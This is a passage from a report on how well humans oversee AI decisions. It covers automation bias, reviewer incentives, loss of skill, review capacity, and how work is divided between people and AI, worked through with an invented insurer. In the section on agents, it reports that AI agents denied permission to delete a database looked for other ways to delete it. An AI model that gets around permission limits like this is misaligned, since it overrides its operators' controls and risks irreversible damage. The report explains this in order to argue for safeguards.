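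In 2021, Gaube and colleagues told some physicians that a piece of advice came from an AI system and others that it came from a human expert. According to Sánchez, wrong advice reduced diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount in both groups. But Buijsman cites an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), a game with financial risks, in which merely knowing that advice came from an AI led people to follow it too much, even against their own assessment. The results may differ because doctors are more used to relying on expert colleagues than players of a money game are, though neither experiment tested that explanation.

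For the insurer, a wrong refusal does the same harm whichever explanation is right. But if reviewers give too much weight to advice of any kind, a course on the weaknesses of AI will not address the whole problem. A second reviewer who sees the first reviewer's verdict may simply follow it instead of the AI's advice.

### When people see the outcomes and still believe the system

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ran two experiments to test whether reviewers learn from seeing how cases turn out. The participants said they were working doctors, and each saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the participant decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

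In the first experiment, with 105 participants, 70 percent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it, whatever their label. The physicians still gave the drug to 89 percent of the patients labelled "highly sensitive" and 56 percent of the others. At the end, they rated its effectiveness at 70 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating was 50 for both.

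The physicians' own decisions helped make the labels look right. At those average rates, a physician would have seen about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients recover and about 14 of the others, simply because more of the first group had received the drug. The physician would also have left only about three of the first group untreated, far too few to show how those patients would do without it.

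In the second experiment, with 118 participants, the drug had no effect, and 70 percent of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians gave it to 78 percent of one group and 37 percent of the other, and rated its effectiveness at 68 and 47, although the correct rating was zero. Someone who counted only the treated patients who recovered would have seen about 16 in the first group and eight in the second, which looks like a difference between the groups.

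The participants knew nothing else about the disease, and the researchers did not say whether anyone had tested the AI, so it was fairly reasonable to trust the labels at first. Doctors with a real patient's history might question them sooner. The ratings that participants gave after 60 outcomes are harder to defend. Participants in the first experiment who considered the AI more reliable were no more likely to follow its labels when treating patients, so asking reviewers how much they trust a system may not reveal who is following it.

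The insurer's reviewers receive worse evidence than these physicians did. Few wrongly refused customers appeal, so a reviewer who approves every refusal will hear few complaints and may conclude that the refusals were right.

### Why careful checking can seem a waste of effort

Checking takes effort and usually finds nothing. A reviewer who weighs only their own costs and benefits will check a claim only if

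chance of an error × reward for finding it > cost of the effort.

Suppose a reviewer values the effort of a careful check at 2 euros. If 4 percent of recommendations are wrong, the reward for finding an error has to exceed 2 ÷ 0.04 = 50 euros to make checking worthwhile. If the vendor improves the system so that only 1 percent are wrong, the reward has to exceed 200 euros. Both figures double if a careful check finds only half of the errors. Money, professional pride, concern for the customer and fear that a manager might discover the mistake can all count towards the reward.

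The total cost depends on what the insurer rewards. Suppose it pays a bonus for every correct final decision. An unchecked recommendation is right 96 percent of the time, so checking raises the chance of earning the bonus by only four percentage points, and the bonus again has to exceed 50 euros. But the insurer now pays it on nearly all 10,000 claims, spending about 500,000 euros a month to correct at most 400 errors. At a 1 percent error rate, it would pay about 2 million euros to correct at most 100. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves more generally that if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of sustaining any effort grows without limit as the AI improves.

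A bonus for each error found would be much cheaper, at about 20,000 euros a month in either case (400 × 50 or 100 × 200). However, the insurer would have to confirm each reported error, since reviewers would otherwise gain by reporting nonexistent ones. It would also not know about the errors nobody found.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this problem the human-AI contracting paradox. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Wharton's summary of their research, describes three ways a rational manager might respond: delaying a better system, preferring a less reliable one that keeps people attentive, or relying on the AI alone and accepting occasional failures. Managers might choose these even when a person and an AI working together would produce the best results.

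Checking is more worthwhile when reviewers can tell where a system is likely to fail. If 300 of the insurer's 400 errors were among 1,000 storm claims, 30 percent of those claims would contain an error, and a reward of 7 euros would be enough to make checking them worthwhile. That is one reason to think about which cases people should review.

Reviewers act on the error rate they believe in, which may differ from the true one. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines how workers' misperceptions of an AI's capability affect their effort. A reviewer who thinks 1 percent of recommendations are wrong when the true figure is 4 percent will consider a 50-euro reward too small, even though it would roughly cover the effort.

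### What happened when recruiters had a better system

The best-known test of this reasoning is Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, an experiment with 181 professional recruiters. Each recruiter assessed 44 job applications and decided whom to interview, based only on mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey that tested people's skills, so the right answers were known. The recruiters worked either without AI or with recommendations from a system of known quality, and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

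The table gives estimates for the last 32 applications, after a practice phase. They leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| AI help | Recommendations followed | Time per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 seconds | 72% |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 30 seconds | 75% |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 19 seconds | 74% |
| Nearly perfect | 85% | 19 seconds | 85% |

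Recruiters with the 75 percent system spent much longer on each application than those with the 85 percent system, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. They also spent longer than recruiters with no AI. The weaker system apparently made people work harder than usual, while the better one barely changed their effort.

The experiment is weak evidence that recruiters decide worse with a better system, though people often cite it as proof. The one-point gap in correct decisions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52 or 0.51, depending on the analysis). On a second measure, which also counted the recruiters' confidence in each decision, the group with the weaker system did better, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

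Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, notes that the descriptions of the two systems differed in wording as well as in the accuracy figure. One system was said to have performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other had performed "well" and made "some". The wording might have caused the effect, and Collins doubts that the accuracy figures would produce it in a new experiment. Collins also points out that the better system alone would have been right 85 percent of the time, so the recruiters who used it made its decisions considerably worse.

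*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) traces much over-reliance on AI to poorly designed incentives. It reports that bonuses adjusted to the situation improved the joint performance of people and AI, but also increased mental effort and reduced the number of tasks people completed. Some people became less willing to follow the AI even where it was clearly better. An insurer whose reviewers are already short of time would have to allow for fewer finished reviews if it used such bonuses.

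### The reviewer's own preferences

A reviewer may read an application closely and still approve its wrongful rejection because the rejection matches their own prejudice. In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. Some used a system designed to be fair, and others used a generic one that discriminated. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports that the professionals were equally likely to follow recommendations from either system.

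The fair system reduced gender bias in the final decisions but not nationality bias. Human review did not filter out the discriminatory system's bias. The participants' own bias also remained, as their preferences influenced their choices about as much with AI as without it.

Even an unprejudiced reviewer could have missed a pattern that appears only across many decisions, so this does not show that the participants approved of the discrimination.

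In interviews and workshops, participants often put their company's interests above their own view of what was fair, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Putting the company first matters in insurance claims because a wrong payment costs the insurer money, while a wrong refusal saves it money. Reviewers who do this may check recommended payments carefully but approve doubtful refusals, without being told to.

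### Rejecting good advice

People can also trust a system too little. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) asked participants to judge whether hotel reviews were deceptive. The participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. Buijsman reports that the AI was right 86 percent of the time, while people were right 55.5 percent of the time without its help, barely better than guessing, and 53.9 percent with it. When they disagreed with the AI, they kept their own answer in 72 percent of cases, even though they earned extra for correct answers.

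The participants would have done far better by copying the AI every time, but they may not have known how poor their own judgement was. Buijsman mentions research that links this kind of under-reliance to people overestimating their own performance. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment made a similar mistake. Those with the nearly perfect system had read that it was right more than 99 percent of the time, but they still rejected about 15 percent of its recommendations.

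Sánchez describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Those who could use the language model GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent, compared with 74 percent for those who could not, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The researchers thought the physicians might have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, or written poor prompts, but did not test either explanation.

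Under-reliance can lead reviewers to add more errors than they remove, even if they catch every wrong output. If the insurer's reviewers found all 400 errors but also changed 5 percent of the right recommendations, they would add 480 new errors.

Neither failure is inevitable. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, AI support raised the number of breast cancers detected in screening from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading work by 44 percent. Sánchez suggests that people work well with AI when they can check its output with little effort. A doctor can quickly look at the spot a system has marked on an image, but checking a fluent written diagnosis takes nearly as much reasoning as making one. Sánchez's suggestion is still a hypothesis, but it fits the incentive calculation. If reviewers valued the effort of a check at 20 cents instead of 2 euros, a reward of just over 5 euros per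 error caught would be enough to make checking worthwhile at a 4 percent error rate.

### Losing the skill to notice

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation: the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are for the rare moments when they have to step in. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this to AI agents and argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users who are asked to approve one action after another may stop paying close attention, which the paper calls approval fatigue. Users also adopt shortcuts, such as taking a fluent answer for an accurate one or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests.

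Their paper is a position paper based on other people's studies, some of which report early results or users' accounts of their own experience. The most direct measurement of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to detect them. In the 1,443 examinations they analysed, all done without AI, the share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4 percent in the three months before the system arrived to 22.4 percent in the three months after.

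The doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI, so the patients and other conditions may have differed between the two periods. Sánchez searched for other direct evidence, found none, and treats the result as an early signal. It does not show that the loss lasts or that it happens in other kinds of work.

*The Institutional Window* (2026) offers a mathematical model of the process. It assumes that people learn when they deal with an AI failure themselves and gradually forget when they let the AI decide. To keep their skill from declining, they have to handle at least this share of cases without decisive help from the AI:

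h = γ / (φπ + γ)

Here π is the AI's failure rate, φ is the speed of learning from failures and γ is the speed of forgetting. If φ is ten times γ, the insurer's reviewers would have to decide about 71 percent of claims themselves at a 4 percent failure rate. At a 1 percent failure rate, they would have to decide about 91 percent, because they would learn less from each case. By the paper's estimate, radiologists would have to read more than nine in ten scans themselves, which would cancel much of the time the AI saves.

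The result depends heavily on the assumption that people learn only from failures. The paper shows that if people also learn from actively checking correct outputs, better AI still increases the required share, unless they learn exactly as much from those checks as from failures. But if they learn half as much, the required share in the example rises only from 16.1 to 16.5 percent. How much people learn from checking correct outputs therefore matters more than the formula suggests, and Dratsch's findings on radiologists are a warning that reading a case alongside a suggestion may not be real practice.

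A search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an AI agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often as part of a long plan. Mitchell and colleagues draw this distinction in reply to people who expect users to adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They add that weak review could make a system worse if developers train it on people's approvals, because tired reviewers will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim. The insurer's vendor would run this risk if it retrained the network on the reviewers' signatures.

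### Signs a manager could see

No single sign is enough to identify a cause. A low override rate is ambiguous, as Sánchez also warns, and even a reviewer who changes 4 percent of the insurer's recommendations may have found none of the errors. The signs below, some of which Mitchell and colleagues propose, are reasons to check a sample of files, but each can also have an innocent explanation.

| Cause | What the manager might see | What else could explain it |
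|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Reviewers' written reasons repeat the system's wording, or reviewers often change their first answer to match it | The system gave the right reason |
| Misplaced trust | Reviewers go on approving as before after a software update or the arrival of a new kind of claim, although complaints rise | Customers have learned how to complain |
| Falling effort | Review times drop while approval rates stay the same, and long files take no longer than short ones | Reviewers have become quicker with practice |
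| Own preferences | One reviewer approves far more refusals than a colleague for the same group of customers | The two receive different kinds of claim |
| Rejecting good advice | A reviewer often overrules the system, and a blind assessor usually agrees with the system | The policy is unclear |
| Loss of skill | Reviewers make more mistakes or ask for help more often when the system is down | They are handling harder cases that day |

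Some causes do not appear in these records. If both of the insurer's reviewers distrust customers from the same district, their approval rates will match, so the manager would have to compare refusals between districts instead. Reviewers who have stopped asking for further documents in expensive or disputed claims may have stopped examining those claims, but the manager will notice only by looking at them separately from the rest.

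Collecting such data is also a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and employers may later use it to judge individual staff. People who know that a number counts against them will try to improve it. If the insurer set a minimum of six minutes per claim, a reviewer could open a file, answer some emails and approve the refusal when the time was up.

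## Choosing which cases people decide and how many they can handle

Even attentive, well-motivated reviewers can examine only a limited number of cases a month. At six minutes each, checking all of the invented insurer's 10,000 claims properly would take seven or eight reviewers. With two, who have 270 hours between them, the insurer has time for 2,700 proper checks. It has to choose which claims to check properly and decide what happens to the other 7,300.

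### When volume exceeds capacity

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the limit as an inequality:

V × L ≤ C

V is the number of outputs that need review in a period, L is the time a proper review of one output takes, and C is the time reviewers have. For the insurer, V × L is 10,000 × 0.1 hours = 1,000 hours, and C is 270 hours. When V × L is greater than C, reviewers have to skip some outputs or read each one less thoroughly.

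Naito argues that if volume stays above reviewers' capacity, people go on approving outputs without really examining them. The argument leaves out work that a program can check mechanically. Naito assumes that people or organisations must answer for errors and so can't simply stop reviewing, that review capacity grows slowly, and that anyone can submit material, so the volume isn't tied to how much reviewers can read. Patent offices fit these assumptions. Japan's received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

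Under these conditions, hiring more reviewers only delays the overload. If the work grows by 30 percent a year, doubling capacity delays it by 2.6 years. Naito therefore favours limiting how much each person may submit, as the preprint server arXiv did in 2026 with a maximum of two papers a month.

An insurer can't limit how many claims a customer makes in a year. It also fits Naito's assumptions less well than a patent office does, because the number of policies it sells limits the number of claims it receives. The argument about growth may therefore not apply to the insurer, but it is already 730 hours short each month.

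Some evidence suggests that reviewers become more lenient when they have less time. American patent examiners get fewer hours per application after a promotion. A 2017 study cited by Naito found that they then searched less and granted more patents, and that those patents were less likely to be valid on average. Promoted examiners have more experience than before, so lack of skill is unlikely to explain the change.

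Managers can easily miss such a decline because they see only the errors that reviewers catch. Suppose the insurer's reviewers catch 200 of the 400 errors when they have enough time, but only 100 when they are rushed. The monthly report would show half as many errors, as if the system had improved, even though the number reaching customers had risen from 200 to 300.

Naito proposes capping reviewers' hours to make the shortage visible. Reviewers would finish a case only after examining it properly, and any cases left over would wait until the next period. The insurer would have 7,300 claims waiting after one month and 14,600 after two. No insurer could let the backlog keep growing like this, so managers would have to decide which claims can go without human review, a decision reviewers will otherwise make themselves by skimming.

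### Code that nobody has time to read

At software companies, AI can already produce more code than people can review. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's stock market prospectus, Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September 2026. In the third quarter, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. The prospectus doesn't define a contribution, and more code is not necessarily more useful work, but someone still has to check that the code is safe to run. An engineer who spent half an hour a day reading colleagues' code in 2024 would need more than 22 hours a day to read 45 times as much at the same pace.

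Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that when code output per engineer had tripled in a year, review became a bottleneck and many changes got only a skim. The company introduced a team of AI agents to review nearly every change, and the share of changes that received substantive comments rose from 16 to 54 percent. Those percentages measure how often changes received comments, so they don't show how many faults were removed or how many the agents missed.

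Some teams have narrowed the human reviewer's job. O'Reilly, the technology publisher, describes five to ten agents checking a code change while the human reviewer skims it for design problems and obvious faults, assuming the agents have dealt with correctness. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* recommends a procedure in which agents' findings alone aren't enough to approve or block a change, and a person responsible for that part of the code must still approve it.

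Such an approval no longer means that a person has checked whether the code works. A company that divides the work this way should write down what the approval covers. Otherwise, its managers may learn only after a failure that everyone thought someone else had read the code. Naito also objects that an AI reviewer can be wrong, so anyone who answers for the result needs evidence that the reviewer is reliable. The company could plant known faults in some changes and count how many the agents find.

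### Ways to divide the work

The table compares five ways to divide decisions between people and an AI system. The hours are based on the assumption that a person spends six minutes on every claim.

| Division of work | Hours a month at the insurer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves every output | 1,000 | Reviewers may follow the system's answer |
| A person sees only uncertain or high-stakes cases | 270, for 2,700 claims | Nobody checks the system's confident mistakes |
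| AI and a person judge separately, and someone examines disagreements | About 1,080 | Both may make the same mistake |
| AI suggests what to find out, and a person decides | At least 1,000 | People may overlook what the AI didn't suggest |
| AI grants, and only people refuse | 270, including an audit | Some wrong payments go out |

Having a person approve every output is the simplest arrangement, and it gives every decision a named owner. It can work if the caseload is small. A company that receives 100 job applications a month needs only ten hours to spend six minutes on each. But reviewers who see the AI's recommendation first may anchor on it, however much time they have.

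Many banks have people decide only the unclear cases. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), from the Berlin research institute HIIG, describes a traffic-light system for loans. Green means approval, red means rejection, and yellow sends the application to a risk analyst, who makes the final decision. Most of the systems in use today use fixed rules rather than modern AI, but a bank could divide the work the same way with a neural network.

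One bank adviser told the researchers about parents on leave who seemed to have no chance of a mortgage. The adviser mentioned them to a caseworker, who found their situation understandable and said to process the application manually. A person could see that a temporary drop in income was less serious than a permanent one. The parents were lucky that their adviser asked, because a wrong red signal is much less likely to reach an analyst than a wrong yellow one.

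This division works only if the system's confidence tends to be lower when it is wrong. Suppose the insurer's reviewers get the 2,700 claims on which the network is least confident. If those claims contain 300 of the 400 errors, good reviewers could remove up to three-quarters of the errors. If the network's confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, those claims would contain only about 108 errors, the same as a random selection. The insurer can check how closely low confidence is linked to errors by comparing the confidence scores with its assessors' blind verdicts.

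Sterz and colleagues describe a more exact method, called conformal prediction. The system produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 99 percent. The system decides if the set has only one answer, and a person chooses if it has several. On certain tasks, people decided more accurately when they had to choose from the set. But the 99 percent is an average across all cases, and the set may contain the right answer much less often for an unusual kind of claim.

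The insurer should also consider what a mistake would cost. A 30 percent chance of error on a €200 bicycle claim puts €60 at risk on average, while a 5 percent chance on a €20,000 kitchen claim puts €1,000 at risk. The kitchen claim should go to a person first, even though the system is more confident about it.

In breast cancer screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In Sweden in 2023, Dembrower and colleagues tested replacing one of them with an AI system that judged each mammogram independently. If either reader flagged a possible cancer, the case was reviewed further. Buijsman reports that this saved a lot of work and improved detection. The AI can't sway the radiologist's first judgement, because the radiologist doesn't see its result. Acting on a flag from either reader can also cause more false alarms, which burden the women and the clinic, so the further review has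 to be good at ruling them out.

In the larger Swedish screening trial, which also found more cancers with less work, the AI sorted the mammograms by risk, so that one radiologist read most of them and two read the riskiest. The radiologists could also see what the AI had marked. Screening can therefore also work without keeping the AI's and the radiologists' judgements separate.

Copying Dembrower's arrangement would not save the insurer any work. The clinic replaced one of two human readers, but the insurer has never had two people read a claim. One blind human verdict on every claim would take 1,000 hours. If the reviewer and the network each got 4 percent of claims wrong, and their mistakes were unrelated, they would disagree on 768 claims, which would take another 77 hours to examine. They would give the same wrong answer on only 16. In practice, some mistakes have a common cause, such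 as a receipt missing from the file. If the reviewer repeated a quarter of the network's 400 errors, the two would agree on those 100 claims and the errors would go unnoticed.

An AI system can also help people without proposing a decision. Zhang and colleagues built one for sepsis in 2024 that suggests hypotheses to consider and further tests that would reduce the uncertainty, rather than predicting whether a patient has the condition. The doctor makes the diagnosis from the results. Buijsman favours this arrangement because it lets the doctor explain the diagnosis. It also gives doctors regular practice in interpreting tests, but they still need to know which tests a patient requires, or they won't notice when the system leaves out an important one.

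For a disputed claim, a similar system might suggest asking the bank whether the March premium arrived. A person would still have to decide all 10,000 claims, and following up the suggestions would take extra time. The insurer would have time to use it only for difficult claims. A suggestion can also reveal what the system has found suspicious. A reviewer who reads "ask for a photograph of the lock" may start to doubt the lock and pay less attention to everything else.

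### Paying automatically and leaving refusals to people

The invented insurer has enough reviewer time to use the arrangement that Zerilli and colleagues described at a health insurer in 2019, where AI could grant claims but only employees could refuse them. Suppose its network recommends paying 7,500 claims and refusing 2,500. The insurer pays the 7,500 automatically and sends the rest to its reviewers, who don't see the network's score or recommendation. At six minutes each, those 2,500 claims take 250 hours. The remaining 20 hours are enough to audit 200 of the automatic payments.

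Suppose also that 200 of the network's 400 errors are wrong payments and 200 are wrong refusals. The wrong refusals no longer reach customers, because people decide those claims afresh. If the reviewers are wrong on 4 percent of the 2,500 claims they decide, they make 100 errors of their own, which together with the 200 wrong payments brings the month's total to about 300. If they instead signed off all 10,000 claims in a minute and a half each, catching 100 errors and adding 96, the total would be 396.

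The advantage depends on how well the reviewers judge these claims, which are probably harder than average. If the reviewers got 8 percent wrong, they would make 200 mistakes, as many as the network. Customers would still benefit from a person who could give a reason and listen to their reply.

The insurer gives up most of its chance to stop the 200 wrong payments. The audit would probably find about five of them, which gives only a rough idea of the total. If the wrong payments average €300, they cost €60,000 a month, which the insurer will eventually recover from honest customers through higher premiums. Checking all 7,500 payments would take 750 hours and save at most €80 an hour, or €40 if reviewers caught only half of the errors, which might barely cover their wages.

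The same calculation gives a very different result for large claims. If 2.7 percent of payments are wrong, a six-minute check of a €20,000 payment protects more than €500 on average. The insurer should therefore set a maximum for automatic payments and send anything above it to a person. It also has to watch for customers who discover what gets paid automatically and adapt their claims, for example by splitting a large loss into several small ones. Random audits make this riskier for them. A person should also decide when the network recommends paying less than the customer asked for, because that means refusing part of the claim.

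Reviewers can still guess what the system recommended, because a claim reaches them only if the network didn't approve it. The employees at Zerilli's insurer were told that these were complicated cases that needed human attention, and they paid a sizeable portion of them. At the invented insurer, 200 of the 2,500 claims, or 8 percent, deserve payment. A reviewer who noticed this could refuse every claim without reading it and be right 92 percent of the time.

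The insurer can weaken this signal by holding back the 200 payments it wants to audit and mixing them, unmarked, with the other claims. Still only about 15 percent of the claims in the queue would deserve payment, but the insurer would also learn whether a reviewer was refusing good claims just because they were in the queue. The drawback is that 200 customers would wait somewhat longer for their money.

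### Agents that take many actions

An AI agent may take hundreds of actions during one job, so approving each one is especially tiring for a person. In June 2026, Eric Brandwine, a vice-president and engineer at Amazon Security, argued that people who do this repeatedly start well but soon do "a poor job". The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* reports his comparison with a hospital emergency room. A nurse responds to every alarm on the first day, but becomes less disciplined after weeks of false alarms and eventually fails to respond to a real emergency. This is an example of the normalisation of deviance, in which people keep taking shortcuts that cause no immediate harm, and the shortcuts become normal practice.

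Amazon prefers to limit in advance what an agent can do. Some rules prohibit destructive actions. Each agent has a maximum set of permissions, which software narrows to suit the task. Each agent also has its own identity, so the activity log shows which agent acted and on whose behalf. The employee who deployed the agent remains responsible for what it does.

Agents can sometimes get around such limits. Brandwine described agents that were supposed to upgrade a database but kept trying to delete and recreate it. When they lacked permission to delete it, they looked for another way to do so. Explaining that the deletion would disrupt a live service worked much better than just forbidding it, but an explanation can't guarantee that the agent will comply. The company also needs backups, because holding an employee responsible doesn't restore a deleted database.

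Brandwine argues against repeated approvals from experience and comparisons with other work, rather than from measurements of people approving agents' actions. The argument agrees with what Mitchell and colleagues wrote about approval fatigue, but Amazon also has a commercial reason to make it. Hembree (2026) points out in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* that Amazon sells services for running agents, and customers can run many more agents if nobody has to approve every action.

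Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that Amazon added reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted code changes after a series of incidents that led to lost orders. Amazon said that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that it happened because an engineer followed inaccurate advice an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. These reviews are compatible with Brandwine's argument, since examining a few risky changes is a very different task from approving one routine command after another.

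An organisation can combine the two approaches by setting limits for routine actions and having people review only those that are hard to undo. Suppose an agent takes 300 actions a day. At 20 seconds each, a person would need 100 minutes to approve them all and would have little idea what most of them were for. If only three of the actions are irreversible, the same person could spend ten minutes on each and still save more than an hour.

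At the insurer, an agent could read claim files, request documents and draft letters on its own, but would need a person's approval to change a customer's bank details or pay more than €500. The insurer should also limit the total the agent can pay in a day, because 100 payments of €499 would each stay under the €500 limit but add up to almost €50,000. The software that controls payments has to enforce these limits, because a written instruction to the agent would not be enough.

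### What a reviewer needs

Sterz and colleagues name four things a person needs to oversee an AI system effectively: the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control and suitable intentions. A reviewer who lacks any of them may let an error through, even if the organisation has chosen the right cases for review.

The insurer's reviewers need to know the policy terms and be able to judge, for instance, whether a photograph shows a forced lock. They should also know which kinds of claim the network handles badly. HIIG found that some bank employees weren't sure whether their system used fixed rules or AI, or what its limitations were. The researchers warn that such employees may accept its recommendations uncritically or question them too much. They recommend regular training in the technology and the procedures.

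Reviewers need the authority to act on what they know. In the banks HIIG studied, front-desk staff talk to the applicants and can see their credit scores, but when the system gives a clear answer, they have no power to decide. A reviewer at the insurer should be able to request a missing document and pay a claim up to a stated sum without asking a manager. Rejecting the system's recommendation should also be no harder than approving it. If approval takes one click and rejection requires a form and a second signature, the insurer is discouraging its reviewers from correcting errors.

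Sterz and colleagues use "self-control" to mean that people can choose an action and carry it out, which also requires them to stay attentive. Their example is a person who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job that may be so uneventful that anyone's mind would wander. The organisation has to change the work, for example with shorter shifts or a mix of tasks, because telling the person to concentrate harder won't help much.

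Whether reviewers have suitable intentions depends partly on what the organisation rewards. A reviewer whose bonus rises when the insurer pays out less has a reason to leave wrong refusals alone. Targets for the number of finished cases can cause similar harm. A check takes six minutes on average, but of the 2,500 claims that go to people, 2,000 might take four minutes each and 500 might take 14, for a total of 250 hours. If the insurer demanded ten finished claims every hour, a reviewer with several disputed claims in a row could meet the target only by rushing the claims that most need time.

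The insurer also has to check that its two reviewers can work well for a combined 270 hours a month. Naito suggests comparing each day's workload with that day's errors and setting the limit below the point at which errors start to increase. Over 21 working days, 135 hours a month each is almost six and a half hours of checking a day. If the records show that reviewers make more mistakes after the fifth hour, the two can work well for only 210 hours a month. That is enough for 2,100 claims, 400 fewer than the network sends them, and leaves no time for the audit. The insurer would then need to hire a third reviewer, let some customers wait longer or pay more claims automatically. It faces the same choice whenever one reviewer is ill, so it should decide in advance what to do. Otherwise, the other reviewer may start to hurry as the queue grows.

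## What the reviewer should see, and in what order

Suppose the invented insurer's network recommends refusing a claim for a €900 bicycle stolen outside a railway station. The file contains a claim form, a receipt, a police report, two photographs and a 40-page policy, and the reviewer has about six minutes to decide. The insurer has to choose what the reviewer sees first, whether to show the network's recommendation at all, and what to show with it.

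If people decide every refusal afresh and only payments are automatic, the reviewers don't need to see the AI's recommendation. Seeing it as a second opinion could help them catch some of their own mistakes, but it could also lead them to abandon a right answer.

### Judging before seeing the answer

A cognitive forcing function is a step, such as a checklist or a compulsory pause, that makes people think about a decision as they make it. Clinicians used such steps to reduce diagnostic errors before anyone applied them to AI. With an AI system, a common version is to have people record their own verdict before they see the recommendation.

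Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested the idea on 199 online participants. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was lower. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75 percent of the meals. In two versions of the task, its suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. In three others, participants saw them only after giving a first answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button. The table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient to replace.

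| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, although people with no AI did much better on those meals. It brought no overall gain. A rough calculation from the table suggests that accuracy fell from about 72 to 67 percent when the AI was right, which would have cancelled the benefit. The three forcing versions did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment supports making people pause but does not show that answering first works better than the other versions.

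Participants who liked and trusted a version more tended to do worse when its suggestions were wrong. A manager who lets reviewers choose the screen they prefer may therefore end up with the one on which they catch the fewest errors.

Later evidence from medicine supports withholding the AI's recommendation until reviewers have formed their own judgement. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a 2026 experiment by Orson Xu and colleagues, in which nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI tool. People who saw the AI's recommendation before forming their own judgement deferred to it more. Physicians did too, especially when the recommendation came with a written explanation.

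In the heart-sound trial by Schlicker and colleagues, by contrast, people who judged first did worse on the last recordings. Chance may explain part of that, but participants who disagreed with the AI also had much less to work with than in the meal task. In the meal task, the AI listed the ingredients it had recognised, so a participant who had picked the rice could see that rice was missing from the list. In the heart-sound trial, the AI gave only the word "normal" or "abnormal". Someone who heard a murmur and then read "normal" could replay the recording, but had no reasons from the AI to examine. Nearly half of the trial's participants also had no professional experience, which may have made them more likely to doubt what they heard.

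People who judge first can also rely too little on the AI. In the hotel-review experiment that Buijsman discusses, they mostly kept their own answers even though the AI was far more accurate. Answering first gives people an opinion of their own, but it doesn't help them decide whether to keep it or accept the AI's.

The insurer can calculate how much that choice matters. Of the 2,500 claims that the network recommends refusing each month, 200 deserve payment. If the reviewers judge first and are wrong on 4 percent of claims of either kind, they will rightly pay 192 and wrongly pay 92, disagreeing with the network on 284 claims in all. If they then saw the recommendation and always deferred to it, they would correct those 92 wrong payments but also refuse the 192 valid claims. Showing them the recommendation would be pointless if they never deferred to it, so it is worth showing only if something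 on the screen helps them tell the 92 claims they wrongly paid from the 192 they rightly paid.

Judging first adds little time at this insurer, because a proper check includes reading the file anyway. The second look adds more. At two minutes for each of the 284 disagreements, it would take about nine and a half hours a month, almost half of the 20 hours the insurer has for auditing automatic payments. A second look at all 2,500 claims would take 83 hours, more than the insurer has.

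Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the extra time may be worthwhile because independent assessment could help people keep their skills. However, it is unclear how long the benefits of forcing last, because researchers have mainly tested such methods in single sessions (De Jong, 2026, *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*). The meal experiment took 15 minutes on average. A reviewer who handles about 60 claims a day could learn to enter a quick guess and wait for the network's answer.

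### Evidence that a reviewer can check

The insurer could show either of these explanations for refusing the bicycle claim:

- "The circumstances of this loss are inconsistent with the level of care expected of policyholders, and several features of the claim suggest increased risk."
- "Clause 12 requires the customer to lock the bicycle to a fixed object. Photograph 2 shows a wooden fence."

The first may sound more authoritative, but it gives the reviewer nothing to check. The second cites a clause and a photograph, which the reviewer can open to see whether they support the reason.

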